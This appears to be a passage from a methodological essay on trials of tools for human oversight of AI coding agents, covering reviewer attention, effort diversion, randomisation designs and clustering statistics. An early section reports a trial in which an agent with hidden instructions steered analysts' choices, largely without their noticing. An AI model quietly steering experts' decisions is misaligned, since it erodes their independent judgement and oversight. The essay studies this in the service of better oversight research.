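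Choices also depend on the setting. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people chose between AI advisers after comparing their advice, then chose advisers for new tasks in which the AI had different roles. At first they chose an adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision 10.1% more often than one that shared their decision but not their reasons. That gap shrank by 9.7 points for the new tasks (p = 0.005). A reviewer who picks a tool after a demonstration may want a different one for her daily work.

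### Anthropic's trial of judgement calls

People usually assume that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a randomised trial of this assumption, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. In the trial, 50 analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate whether an advisory programme had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and recommended whether to expand the programme or end it.

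The analysts faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*. They could measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, compare productivity levels or changes over time, cover all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme, and weight farms by production or count them equally.

A separate coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, including the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

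On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the range, from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for the measure of productivity. An analyst who ignored the agent would have matched the coin half the time. The effect of the agent's lean is therefore the difference between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent did not, which is $0.86-0.14$, or 72 percentage points (p < 0.001). If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined about 72% of the choices. The other 28% would have been the same either way, and half of them matched the agent's option by chance.

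Analysts who had already taken a side when the agent gave its view switched in 60% of decisions where the agent disagreed with them and in 6% where it agreed. But KIberblick reports that the agent stated its view first in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 54% of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when it did not. The registered estimate was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, which TecnoAndroid describes as one-sided. A two-sided test would give about 0.14. The agent may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this was also uncertain (23 points, p = 0.110). The agent could still have shaped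 the recommendation through the earlier decisions, because those determined the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned leans correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

The analysts' own accounts showed little of this. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, but only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, although 77% repeated at least one of its arguments. Of those asked, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident as the rest.

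Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture, and one comparison directly supports this. Obozrevatel reports that the agent influenced analysts who claimed the recommendation as their own about as much as those who gave the agent more credit. Feeling ownership of the recommendation therefore did not indicate independence from the agent, although with about 25 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

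The 86% and 52% figures refer to different decisions, so the contrast between them is less damning than it looks. The analysts claimed ownership of the final recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was small and uncertain. They also weren't necessarily denying its influence when they left it out of their explanations. An analyst who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will naturally give a reason for it, wherever the reason came from. If the agent's argument convinced her, she can fairly call the decision hers. The trial can't distinguish analysts who were convinced from those who just went along with the agent.

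It also didn't measure overreliance, because neither option was wrong. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the agent had instructions to push for one side. Ordinary agents have leanings too, since an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs, but they may not argue for them as hard. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. A separate group of 11 chose to work without AI and took longer (a median of 90 minutes against 65). Six of the 11 made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who had the agent. The group without AI was also less experienced, so Mediafax rightly warns against crediting the agent with the difference.

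### Developers who thought they were faster

To judge how much a tool affected her, a reviewer has to guess what she would have done without it. Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein (2025) compared such guesses with measurements in a trial at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

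The developers expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones, and METR's 2026 follow-up had its own difficulties. The more lasting lesson is the gap between how fast the work felt and how fast it was. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less time writing code and more time prompting, waiting and reading the AI's output. Perhaps the work felt quicker because it took less effort, though the trial didn't test that. Researchers who want to know whether an oversight tool saves time should measure how long reviewers take rather than rely on their impressions.

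People can also fail to notice that their AI is worse than someone else's. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold goods for people at the company, and in two of the four runs each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals as about equally fair (4.06 against 4.05). Of the 28 people who had both models in different runs, 17 preferred the run with the stronger one, which is not clearly more than chance.

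### When to ask, and what biases the answers

Researchers should ask about trust and confidence before assigning reviewers to groups, and again after the last scored case. They should ask about workload straight after a block of reviews, before the reviewer learns her score, because hearing that she missed five faults may make her remember the work as harder. Questions can also change behaviour. For example, a reviewer may check more carefully after answering a question about responsibility. If researchers need answers partway through, they can ask a random half of each group and see whether detection differs between the halves.

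Participants often try to please the researcher. *Yours is Better!* (Dell et al., 2012) found that people in India who were shown two technologies were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the one they thought the interviewer had developed, even when the two were identical. The makers of an oversight tool should therefore not run the survey about it. Reviewers who know which group they are in also have other motives. Those without the tool may rate their workload higher because colleagues have help, while those with it may praise it to keep it, or criticise it if they expect it to replace them. Keeping individual answers from managers removes some of these motives.

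Even honest answers may not be comparable, because access to the tool can change what reviewers mean by a given score. Suppose a reviewer rates her thoroughness at 7 out of 10. After a month of critiques that point out faults she would have missed, she checks more carefully but rates herself at 5, because her standard has risen. Researchers in medicine and education call this response shift. To check for it, both groups can rate the same imaginary reviewer who runs the tests, reads half the changes and approves the rest. If the control group gives her 6 for thoroughness and the tool group gives her 4, the groups are using the scale differently. Questions about quantities, such as how many of the last 20 approved changes are faulty, are less affected.

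### Did trust cause the change in detection?

Suppose reviewers with a tool trust the coding agent more and find fewer faults than the control group. It is tempting to conclude that they found fewer faults because they trusted the agent more. Mediation analysis tries to test such explanations by splitting the tool's effect into a part that passes through trust and a part that doesn't. The usual version fits two equations:

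$$M=\alpha_0+aZ+e_1,\qquad Y=\beta_0+c'Z+bM+e_2,$$

where $Z$ is 1 for reviewers with access and 0 for the rest, $M$ is trust, $Y$ is the share of faults found, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are everything else that affects trust and detection. The part through trust is $a\times b$, and the rest is $c'$.

Random assignment of access makes $a$ a fair estimate of the tool's effect on trust. It does nothing of the kind for $b$, because nobody randomly assigned trust. In this invented trial, half of each group are careful reviewers and half are hurried ones:

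| Reviewers | Trust in the agent (0–10) | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, no tool | 4 | 70% |
| Hurried, no tool | 6 | 50% |
| Careful, with the tool | 5 | 65% |
| Hurried, with the tool | 7 | 45% |

In this example, trust has no effect on detection. The tool raises everyone's trust by one point and lowers detection by five points because reviewers stop looking at lines without a critique. Hurried reviewers trust the agent more and find fewer faults, so within each group, each extra point of trust is associated with a 10-point drop in detection. The analysis therefore gives $a=1$ and $b=-10$, which implies that the rise in trust lowered detection by 10 points. Since detection fell by only five points in total, the analysis also implies that the tool would have improved detection by five points if trust had stayed the same. Both conclusions are false, and an organisation that acted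 on them would try to reduce trust in the agent while reviewers continued to skip lines without a critique.

Adjusting for carefulness would fix this example, but real reviewers also differ in ways that nobody measured. Causation can also run the other way, since a reviewer who finds many faults has good reason to trust the agent less. Measuring trust before the scored cases helps with reverse causation but not with unmeasured differences between reviewers. Researchers can calculate how strong such a difference would have to be to produce the apparent effect of trust.

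A better test would be to vary reviewers' trust directly. Researchers could give a random half of each group an accurate report of how often the agent makes mistakes, then measure whether trust and detection both change. If the report also describes the mistakes, it might improve detection by showing reviewers what kinds to look for. Reporting only the error rate reduces this risk, but it may still make reviewers more alert without changing how much they trust the agent.

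## Does the tool draw effort away from other oversight?

A tool that critiques code line by line won't help a reviewer notice that an agent solved the wrong problem. If she spends her time checking the tool's critiques, she may catch more of the faults it covers and fewer of the others. This is diversion of effort, a shift of time or attention from other oversight work to what the tool covers.

Suppose a set of cases contains 100 faults of kinds that a tool covers and 50 of kinds that it doesn't. The results are invented:

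| | Without the tool | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered faults found (of 100) | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Uncovered faults found (of 50) | 30 | 15 | −15 |
| All faults found (of 150) | 90 | 95 | +5 |
| Weighted total, if each uncovered fault counts three times | 150 | 125 | −25 |

A trial that planted only faults the tool covers would show a gain of 20 points. If uncovered faults are included and every fault counts equally, the tool still helps slightly. If an uncovered fault is three times as serious as a covered one, weighted detection falls from 150 to 125. The tool does net harm whenever an uncovered fault is more than 1.33 times as serious as a covered one.

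The result also depends partly on which faults the researchers plant. Reviewers gain 20 percentage points on covered faults and lose 30 on uncovered ones, so if all faults are equally severe, the tool stops helping overall once uncovered faults make up more than 40% of the total. If uncovered faults are three times as severe as covered ones, that limit drops to about 18%.

The ledger doesn't show where the reviewers' effort went. They may have read less of each case, hurried through some or neglected other duties, or their employer may have cut other checks.

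### Attention within a case

People searching a complex scene have to decide when to stop. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, note that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked and can rarely check every item. A reviewer may therefore feel that she has finished once she has dealt with everything the tool flagged. If the tool is drawing her effort away from the unflagged material, she will look at less of it and find fewer of its faults than she would without the tool.

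Radiologists have worked with such flags for years. *The message matters* (2024) describes computer-aided detection as usually placing a conspicuous mark over tissue that an algorithm classifies as suspicious. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. The study included 12 radiologists and 150 cases, half of them with cancer, according to Iversen's *AI system found to boost mammo lesion detection without increasing reading time* (2025).

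Accuracy improved with the AI. According to the abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces, the radiologists looked at the region of the lesion for 5.4 seconds with the AI and 4.4 seconds without it (p = 0.006). The share of the breast that they looked at closely fell from 11.1% to 9.5% with the AI (p = 0.004). Reading time barely changed, at 30.8 seconds with the AI and 29.4 without it (p = 0.33), so measuring only time per case would not have revealed the change in where the radiologists looked.

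Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and the better accuracy supports that description. Whether it would stay efficient depends on the cancers that the AI scores low, because radiologists now look less at the tissue containing them. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) also cautions that having so many cancers in the set may have changed how the radiologists searched. In an accompanying editorial, Jeremy Wolfe called for a test in a real screening population.

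A pilot study of chest X-rays found the opposite change in coverage. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 images with boxes around suspected nodules, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. With the boxes, the radiologists covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer. However, they all read with the boxes first, so practice could explain some of the difference. The eye-movement analysis also included only images on which a box correctly marked the nodule.

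The results were more worrying on the 12 images with a nodule but no box. One radiologist was right on eight of them without the tool and only two with it, while the other two radiologists did slightly better with the tool. With so few radiologists and images, this shows only that a large loss of accuracy is possible, but an average across the three radiologists would have hidden most of that loss.

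The code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues shows why narrower attention can be harmful. Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more faults than those who worked from scratch, but the extra ones were mostly minor. For example, GPT-4 suggested explaining code that was already fairly clear, but missed a serious bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. The experiment was too small to rule out moderate effects.

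### Time between cases

A tool can also change how reviewers divide their time among cases. Suppose a reviewer has five hours for ten code changes and spends 30 minutes on each. With a tool that flags three of them as risky, she spends 58 minutes on each flagged change and 18 on each of the others. Her average is still 30 minutes, so it doesn't reveal the shift. A trial can check for this shift by measuring whether reviewers with the tool spend less time on unflagged cases and detect a smaller share of the faults in them.

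Long output can have the same effect even without risk flags, because someone has to read it. In the study by Tufano and colleagues, GPT-4's reviews listed between 0 and 14 issues. Reviewing times varied more among developers who received these reviews than among those who worked from scratch, and the researchers suggest the length of the reviews as one reason.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Among those asked how they used AI for reviewing, 13% used it to decide which changes to review first, and 25% used it to decide where to look within a change. Some interviewees could no longer use an author's track record to judge how closely to read a change, because they didn't know how much of the work the author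 had done. This gives reviewers more reason to let a tool set their priorities, but it also increases the harm if the tool sets them badly.

### Work that the tool does not support

Checking finished work is only part of oversight. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers also set rules for an agent before it starts, plan the task with it and watch it work. A critique tool supports none of these activities. It also gives reviewers a queue of comments that each need an answer, but no reminder to tighten an agent's permissions. If the tool draws effort away from these activities, researchers should see fewer rules written, fewer agents stopped partway through a task and more incidents without a follow-up.

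The survey by Newman and colleagues suggests that reviewing can crowd out other duties. In it, 28% of respondents said that reviewing affected their other responsibilities at least half the time. While 32% said this had become more common since the arrival of AI-written code and 21% said it had become rarer, the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). Most respondents (62%) agreed that reviewing now felt less like a chance to mentor colleagues, and 19% disagreed.

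These are the impressions of the 9% of invited developers who responded. They also describe the effects of a large volume of AI-written code, not of a review tool. Respondents who used AI for reviewing had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, but this may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

### The organisation's other checks

A manager who sees a tool catching faults may decide that a second reviewer or a monthly audit is no longer needed. Running the tool also takes staff time. In the survey, 55% of respondents asked about ways to improve AI review had written or seen reusable instructions for their own team or codebase, and 25% had fed people's corrections back into the instructions. The signs of diversion at this level are fewer other checks and more hours spent running the tool, often by people who aren't reviewers and whom a trial wouldn't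 normally track.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of such a change. It follows 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The number of code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

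Multiplying those shares by the growth in output suggests that the total number of changes with a human review more than doubled, and that the number with a written comment rose by about two-thirds. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. On average, each change received less human attention, and AI review made up for much of the difference.

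This evidence is observational. He and colleagues estimated AI's effect on output by comparing developers before and after they adopted it, but they only describe the trends in reviewing. Without a comparison company, nobody can tell how much human review the automated reviewers displaced and how much would have disappeared anyway as output grew. Some of the substitution was deliberate, since the company eventually began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

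The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But someone has to notice a fault before developers can reverse the change that caused it, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects as well as code that is hard to maintain.

### Rewards for what is easy to measure

One explanation for diversion comes from economics. In 1991, Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom argued that when a job includes several tasks, rewarding the ones that are easy to measure draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

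A simplified version of the argument applies to a reviewer who chooses how many hours to spend on covered faults, $h_c$, and uncovered faults, $h_u$. She maximises

$$w_cB_c(h_c)+w_uB_u(h_u)-C(h_c+h_u),$$

where $B_c$ and $B_u$ are the faults she finds, $w_c$ and $w_u$ are what each find is worth to her, and $C$ is the cost of her time. Each extra hour on either kind finds fewer faults than the last, and each extra hour of work is more tiring. She does best when the last hour on each kind of fault is worth exactly what it costs her:

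$$w_cB_c'(h_c)=w_uB_u'(h_u)=C'(h_c+h_u).$$

If her manager starts to reward covered faults, $w_c$ rises and she spends more hours on them. That makes every further hour of work harder for her, so she cuts back on uncovered faults, even though they are worth as much to her as before. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure an important task may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward only the tasks it can measure. Another option is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

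The argument fits organisations that count flags resolved or changes merged. The company that He and colleagues studied measured progress by merged changes per engineer, which reflected the rise in output but not the reduction in review. Developers did not seem to inflate the figure by splitting their work into smaller changes, since the typical change got larger. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed mentioned a need "to merge 3 PRs a week" (pull requests, or proposed code changes), and another complained that nobody factored reviewing into expectations of speed.

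The argument fits less well when a tool changes how fast reviewers find faults but not what they earn for finding them. If the tool makes every hour spent on covered faults more productive, it acts like a higher reward. But if it lists most of the covered faults and a reviewer can confirm them in minutes, she will find few more by spending another hour on them. The model then predicts that she will spend more time on uncovered faults. If she spends less time on them, she may be stopping early or wrongly assuming that the tool has checked everything.

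The right remedy depends on why reviewers miss faults the tool does not cover. If the cause is incentives, paying reviewers to find those faults would help. If the flags capture reviewers' attention, it may be better to hide them at first. Tufano and colleagues recommend using an AI's review only after a manual inspection, and Matsumoto and colleagues note that showing marks at the end lets radiologists carry out their usual search first. A trial could randomly assign both the payment scheme and the timing of the flags to see which restores detection of the faults the tool does not cover.

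### Measuring where effort goes

The most direct way to measure what reviewers miss because of the tool is to plant faults outside its scope. Before the trial, researchers can run the tool on all the planted faults and class any it doesn't flag as uncovered. They should then compare how many of these uncovered faults reviewers find with and without the tool. Comparing covered with uncovered faults within one group would be misleading, because faults that a tool misses may also be harder for people to find. Some of the planted faults should lie outside the cases reviewers are given, such as an agent with permissions it doesn't need. Planting too many uncovered faults would teach reviewers that the tool misses a lot.

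Activity logs can show which files a reviewer opened, how long each was on the screen and whether she ran the tests. Tufano and colleagues collected such logs through an add-on to the developers' code editor, but had to discard 13 of the 72 time records as obvious errors. A log is better evidence that a reviewer skipped something than that she checked it, because she may open a file without reading it.

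Randomly timed questions can measure time spent on work that leaves no log. A phone or computer displays "What are you working on right now?" at unpredictable moments, and the share of a reviewer's answers that name a duty estimates the share of time she spends on it. With 20 reviewers answering five questions a day for ten days, an estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the answers were independent. The true margin is wider because answers from the same reviewer tend to be similar. Reviewers may also ignore the question when they are concentrating hardest, which would lead to underestimates of the time spent on demanding work.

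To see the whole cost, researchers need the hours that staff spend on all their duties. These weekly hours for one reviewer are invented:

| Duty | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing 40 code changes | 20 | 16 |
| Reading agents' logs | 8 | 5 |
| Following up past incidents | 6 | 4 |
| Planning tasks with agents | 4 | 3 |
| Maintaining the tool's instructions | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 38 | 38 |

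Time per case falls by 20%, from 30 minutes to 24, but the reviewer saves no time overall, and her oversight work outside code review falls from 18 hours to 12. An increase in time per case can mislead too. It might be worthwhile if the tool prompted her to spend longer on each change and search the unflagged code as well.

### A fixed time budget or free allocation

With a fixed time budget, both groups get the same number of hours for the same work and decide how to divide them. Any time reviewers spend on flags must come from something else in the trial, so diversion is easy to see. The work should include more than one duty, perhaps a queue of code changes, an agent's log and an unresolved incident, because reviewers who have only code changes to review have no other duty to neglect.

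Free allocation is more realistic than a fixed time budget because reviewers decide how long to work on the cases, as they would in an ordinary week. But any extra time that assisted reviewers spend may come from duties that the trial didn't record. Trials that use free allocation therefore need to record hours on all duties, which isn't necessary with a fixed budget.

Testing reviewers both with a fixed time budget and with unlimited time can help explain why those using the tool miss more of the faults it doesn't cover. If they miss more than unassisted reviewers only under the fixed budget, the likely cause is a shortage of time, and the organisation could give them more. If they miss just as many with unlimited time, the tool's flags have probably changed where they look or when they feel finished, and extra hours alone won't help.

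### When moving effort is an improvement

Defenders of these tools can reply that the tools are meant to move effort. If a tool reliably finds a certain kind of bug, reviewers waste time by continuing to search for it by hand. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the change because AI had dealt with the minor problems first.

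The same survey gives reasons for doubt. Since the arrival of AI-written code, 47% of respondents said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said it had become less common. A reviewer may concentrate on design because a tool has checked the details or because she no longer has time to check them, and her survey answer could be the same in both cases. Among respondents asked about the effects of AI review, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their own reviewing, but nobody measured whether they caught more design faults.

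Reallocating reviewers' effort should at least maintain severity-weighted detection across all the work, including whatever reviewers stopped doing. If they stop checking for some kind of fault, the tool or another person should catch it, and someone should have measured how often they do. *READY or Not* applies a similar rule to choosing which cases people review. It finds the cheapest policy that meets its reliability target, then tests that policy on cases that weren't used to choose it.

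Researchers can also test whether assisted reviewers spend too much time on flagged material by randomly assigning some of them to move ten hours from flagged to unflagged material. Suppose those reviewers find four more uncovered faults, each three times as serious as a covered one, but five fewer covered faults. Weighted detection rises by seven, so assisted reviewers had been spending too little time on unflagged material. A fall in weighted detection would have meant that those ten hours were better spent on the flagged material.

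## Should access be assigned by case, by reviewer or by team?

Researchers can randomise access to the tool by case, reviewer, team or week. The choice affects what a trial estimates and how many reviewers it needs. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) explain that with a medical alert, the doctor receives the help but researchers measure the patient's health, so they can randomise either doctors or patients. They reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and identified both designs as common.

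### Assignment by case in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is a good example of assignment by case. The judge, like a reviewer, decided some cases with an algorithm's help and others without it, although the trial didn't test oversight of AI. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return.

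*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that assigned access by case. A court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the number was even. Only the clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors couldn't time a charge to get an even one. Assigning by case number isn't truly random, but the two groups of cases had similar backgrounds.

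Assigning access by case holds the reviewer, her workplace and the period constant. That mattered here because the county was changing other things too. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that the county had shortened the wait between arrest and hearing and sent more people text reminders of their court dates. In a before-and-after comparison, researchers might have mistaken the effect of the reminders for an effect of the scores. In the trial, the reminders could affect odd- and even-numbered cases alike.

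Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the first year. The judge gave signature bonds in 74.8% of cases without the scores and 74.4% with them. But in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0). Some decisions became harsher and others more lenient, so the share of signature bonds barely changed.

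To find out whether the decisions also became more accurate, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with missing information. A decision was wrong if someone given a signature bond missed court, or if someone given cash bail would have turned up without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly. However, random assignment gives both groups, on average, the same share of people who would turn up without bail. If fewer of these people get signature bonds in one group, more of them must be getting cash bail. The difference in the rate of wrong decisions is therefore

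$$\left(m_1-m_0\right)-\left(s_1-s_0\right),$$

where $m$ is the share of all cases that end in a signature bond and a missed court date, $s$ is the share that end in a signature bond and no missed date, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the scores. The counts in Imai and colleagues give $m_1-m_0=0.2$ points and $s_1-s_0=-0.6$ points, so the judge made about 0.8 points more wrong decisions with the scores. The margin of error on this simple calculation is about 7 points either way, and Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the details of each case, found no significant change. The same method would work in an oversight trial where faults come to light only in approved cases, provided that the tool affects what comes to light only through the reviewer's decision.

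*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the full 30 months. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received signature bonds in cases with the scores, compared with 58% in cases without. But across all cases, 28% of those with the scores and 27% of those without led to a new crime, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Danser and colleagues suspect that the scores did not predict behaviour well in Dane County and that bail had little effect on behaviour.

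### What one judge cannot establish

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that only one judge took part in the trial that Imai and colleagues analysed. Danser and colleagues refer to the officials in the plural, so later hearings may have involved others. The standard error of 2.0 points reflects how much the result could have varied if different cases had received even numbers, but not how much it could have varied with a different judge. Another judge might have ignored the scores or followed them every time, and 10,000 more cases before the first judge would not have revealed this.

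The trial also couldn't show how the judge would behave if he or she had scores for every case. Raji and Liu suggest that a judge who wants to be consistent might ignore scores that are available for only some cases. Assignment by case estimates the effect of showing the tool on one more case to someone who already has it on about half of them. This equals the effect of full access only if seeing the tool on one case doesn't affect decisions on the others.

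### Assignment by reviewer, team or period

When researchers assign access by reviewer, each reviewer has the tool either for the whole trial or not at all. Both groups can judge the same cases in the same weeks. If reviewers don't affect one another, comparing the groups estimates the full-access effect, which Wang and Baiocchi call the global treatment effect. But reviewers differ in skill, so one group may be better by chance.

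Assignment by team suits reviewers who share a queue or discuss their cases, because one reviewer's access to the tool could affect the work of colleagues without it. Everyone in a team is in the same group, and the comparison estimates the effect of giving the tool to a whole team, including any change in how its members divide the work. This design usually needs the most people because members of a team have the same manager and similar habits. A trial with eight teams of five therefore provides far less information than one with 40 unconnected reviewers.

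With assignment by period, a team has the tool in some randomly chosen weeks and not in others. This compares the same people with and without the tool, and it works for tools that researchers can't switch on for just one person, such as one that reorders a shared queue. It estimates the effect of a week with the tool on a team that has already had it in earlier weeks, so habits from those weeks may blur the comparison. Precision depends mainly on the number of weeks, because cases in the same week may share a release deadline or a staff shortage. Researchers should switch the tool on and off many times, since a single switch would be little better than a before-and-after comparison.

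### Why 2,000 reviews can be worth 339

Suppose 40 reviewers each judge 50 faulty cases, mixed in with sound ones, and half of the reviewers have the tool. The 2,000 judgements of faulty cases are not independent, because a skilled reviewer catches more faults than average across her 50 cases. Her last 20 results therefore add little to what researchers learned about her from the first 30.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how similar results from the same reviewer are. It is the share of the variance in results that lies between reviewers. If reviewers catch 60% of faults on average, an ICC of 0.1 means that their true detection rates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The variance of one reviewer's average over $m$ cases is

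$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\times\text{ICC}\right],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the similarity of results from the same reviewer inflates the variance. Here it is $1+49\times0.1=5.9$, and $2{,}000/5.9$ is about 339. The trial is as precise as one with 339 independent observations.

| Reviewers | Faulty cases each | Total results | Design effect | Effective observations |
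|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 5.9 | 339 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 10.9 | 367 |
| 80 | 50 | 4,000 | 5.9 | 678 |

Doubling the number of cases per reviewer adds 28 effective observations, while doubling the number of reviewers adds 339. With 40 reviewers, the effective sample size cannot exceed $40/0.1=400$, however many cases each one reviews.

Researchers who treat all 2,000 results as independent would report a margin of error of about 4 points for the difference between the groups, when the true margin is about 10. If the tool had no effect, they would still find a statistically significant effect at the 0.05 threshold about 42% of the time.

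Assigning access by team adds another level of clustering. If the 40 reviewers work in eight teams of five, and teammates' average scores have a correlation of 0.2, the further design effect is $1+4\times0.2=1.8$. The 2,000 results are then equivalent to about 188 independent observations.

### When cases vary as well as reviewers

These figures account only for differences between reviewers, but cases also differ. Some faults are harder to find, and the tool will help more with some than with others. If all 40 reviewers judge the same 50 faults and the tool happens to be unusually helpful with those 50, adding reviewers won't correct the overestimate. Reviewers and cases are crossed in this design, which means that each reviewer judges many cases and many reviewers judge each case.

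A mixed model allows for both sources of variation:

$$Y_{ijz}=\mu+r_i+c_j+(\tau+a_i+b_j)z+e_{ijz}.$$

$Y_{ijz}$ is 1 if reviewer $i$ catches the fault in case $j$ and 0 if she misses it, and $z$ is 1 with the tool and 0 without it. The average detection rate without the tool is $\mu$, and the tool's average effect is $\tau$. The terms $r_i$ and $c_j$ are the reviewer's skill and the case's easiness, each relative to the average. The terms $a_i$ and $b_j$ are how far the tool's effect differs from $\tau$ for this reviewer and for this case. Everything else is in $e_{ijz}$. The model is "mixed" because it treats $\mu$ and $\tau$ as fixed numbers and the reviewer and case terms as random draws from larger populations. Statisticians often prefer a logistic version for yes-or-no outcomes, but this one gives effects in percentage points. An analysis that leaves out $b_j$ supports conclusions only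 about the cases in the trial.

Radiologists have long faced the same problem when they test imaging systems, and their answer is the multi-reader, multi-case trial. In the usual version, every radiologist reads every image both with and without the system. Skill and difficulty then cancel, because each radiologist is compared with herself on the same image. Methods from the 1990s, such as the Obuchowski–Rockette method, estimate the remaining uncertainty from both readers and cases. With $R$ reviewers and $C$ cases, the variance of the estimated effect is

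$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau)=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{C}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{RC}.$$

Suppose the tool's effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between reviewers ($\sigma_a$) and 20 points between cases ($\sigma_b$), and the remaining noise has one of 40 points ($\sigma_e$):

| Reviewers | Cases | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 150 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 300 | 3.2 |
| 24 | 150 | 2.8 |
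| 1 | 1,800 | 10.1 |

The first and last rows involve the same number of readings, but with one reviewer the standard error can never fall below 10 points, however many cases she judges. This limits the Dane County analysis as evidence about judges in general. Reading every case both with and without the tool also lowers the standard error substantially. If the 12 reviewers in the first row were split into six with the tool and six without, and their skill had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would be 9.9 points instead of 3.6.

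Radiologists can often reread an image weeks later without remembering it, but a programmer will probably remember finding an unusual bug, and an auditor who knows a model's hidden behaviour can't audit it afresh. Researchers can avoid this problem by having each reviewer judge each case only once. For example, half of the reviewers see cases 1 to 25 with the tool and cases 26 to 50 without it, and the other half do the reverse. Every reviewer then works with and without the tool, and different people judge each case under the two conditions. Researchers should also vary which condition comes first, or improvement from practice may look like an effect of the tool, as it could have in the chest X-ray study by Matsumoto and colleagues.

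### Getting more out of few reviewers

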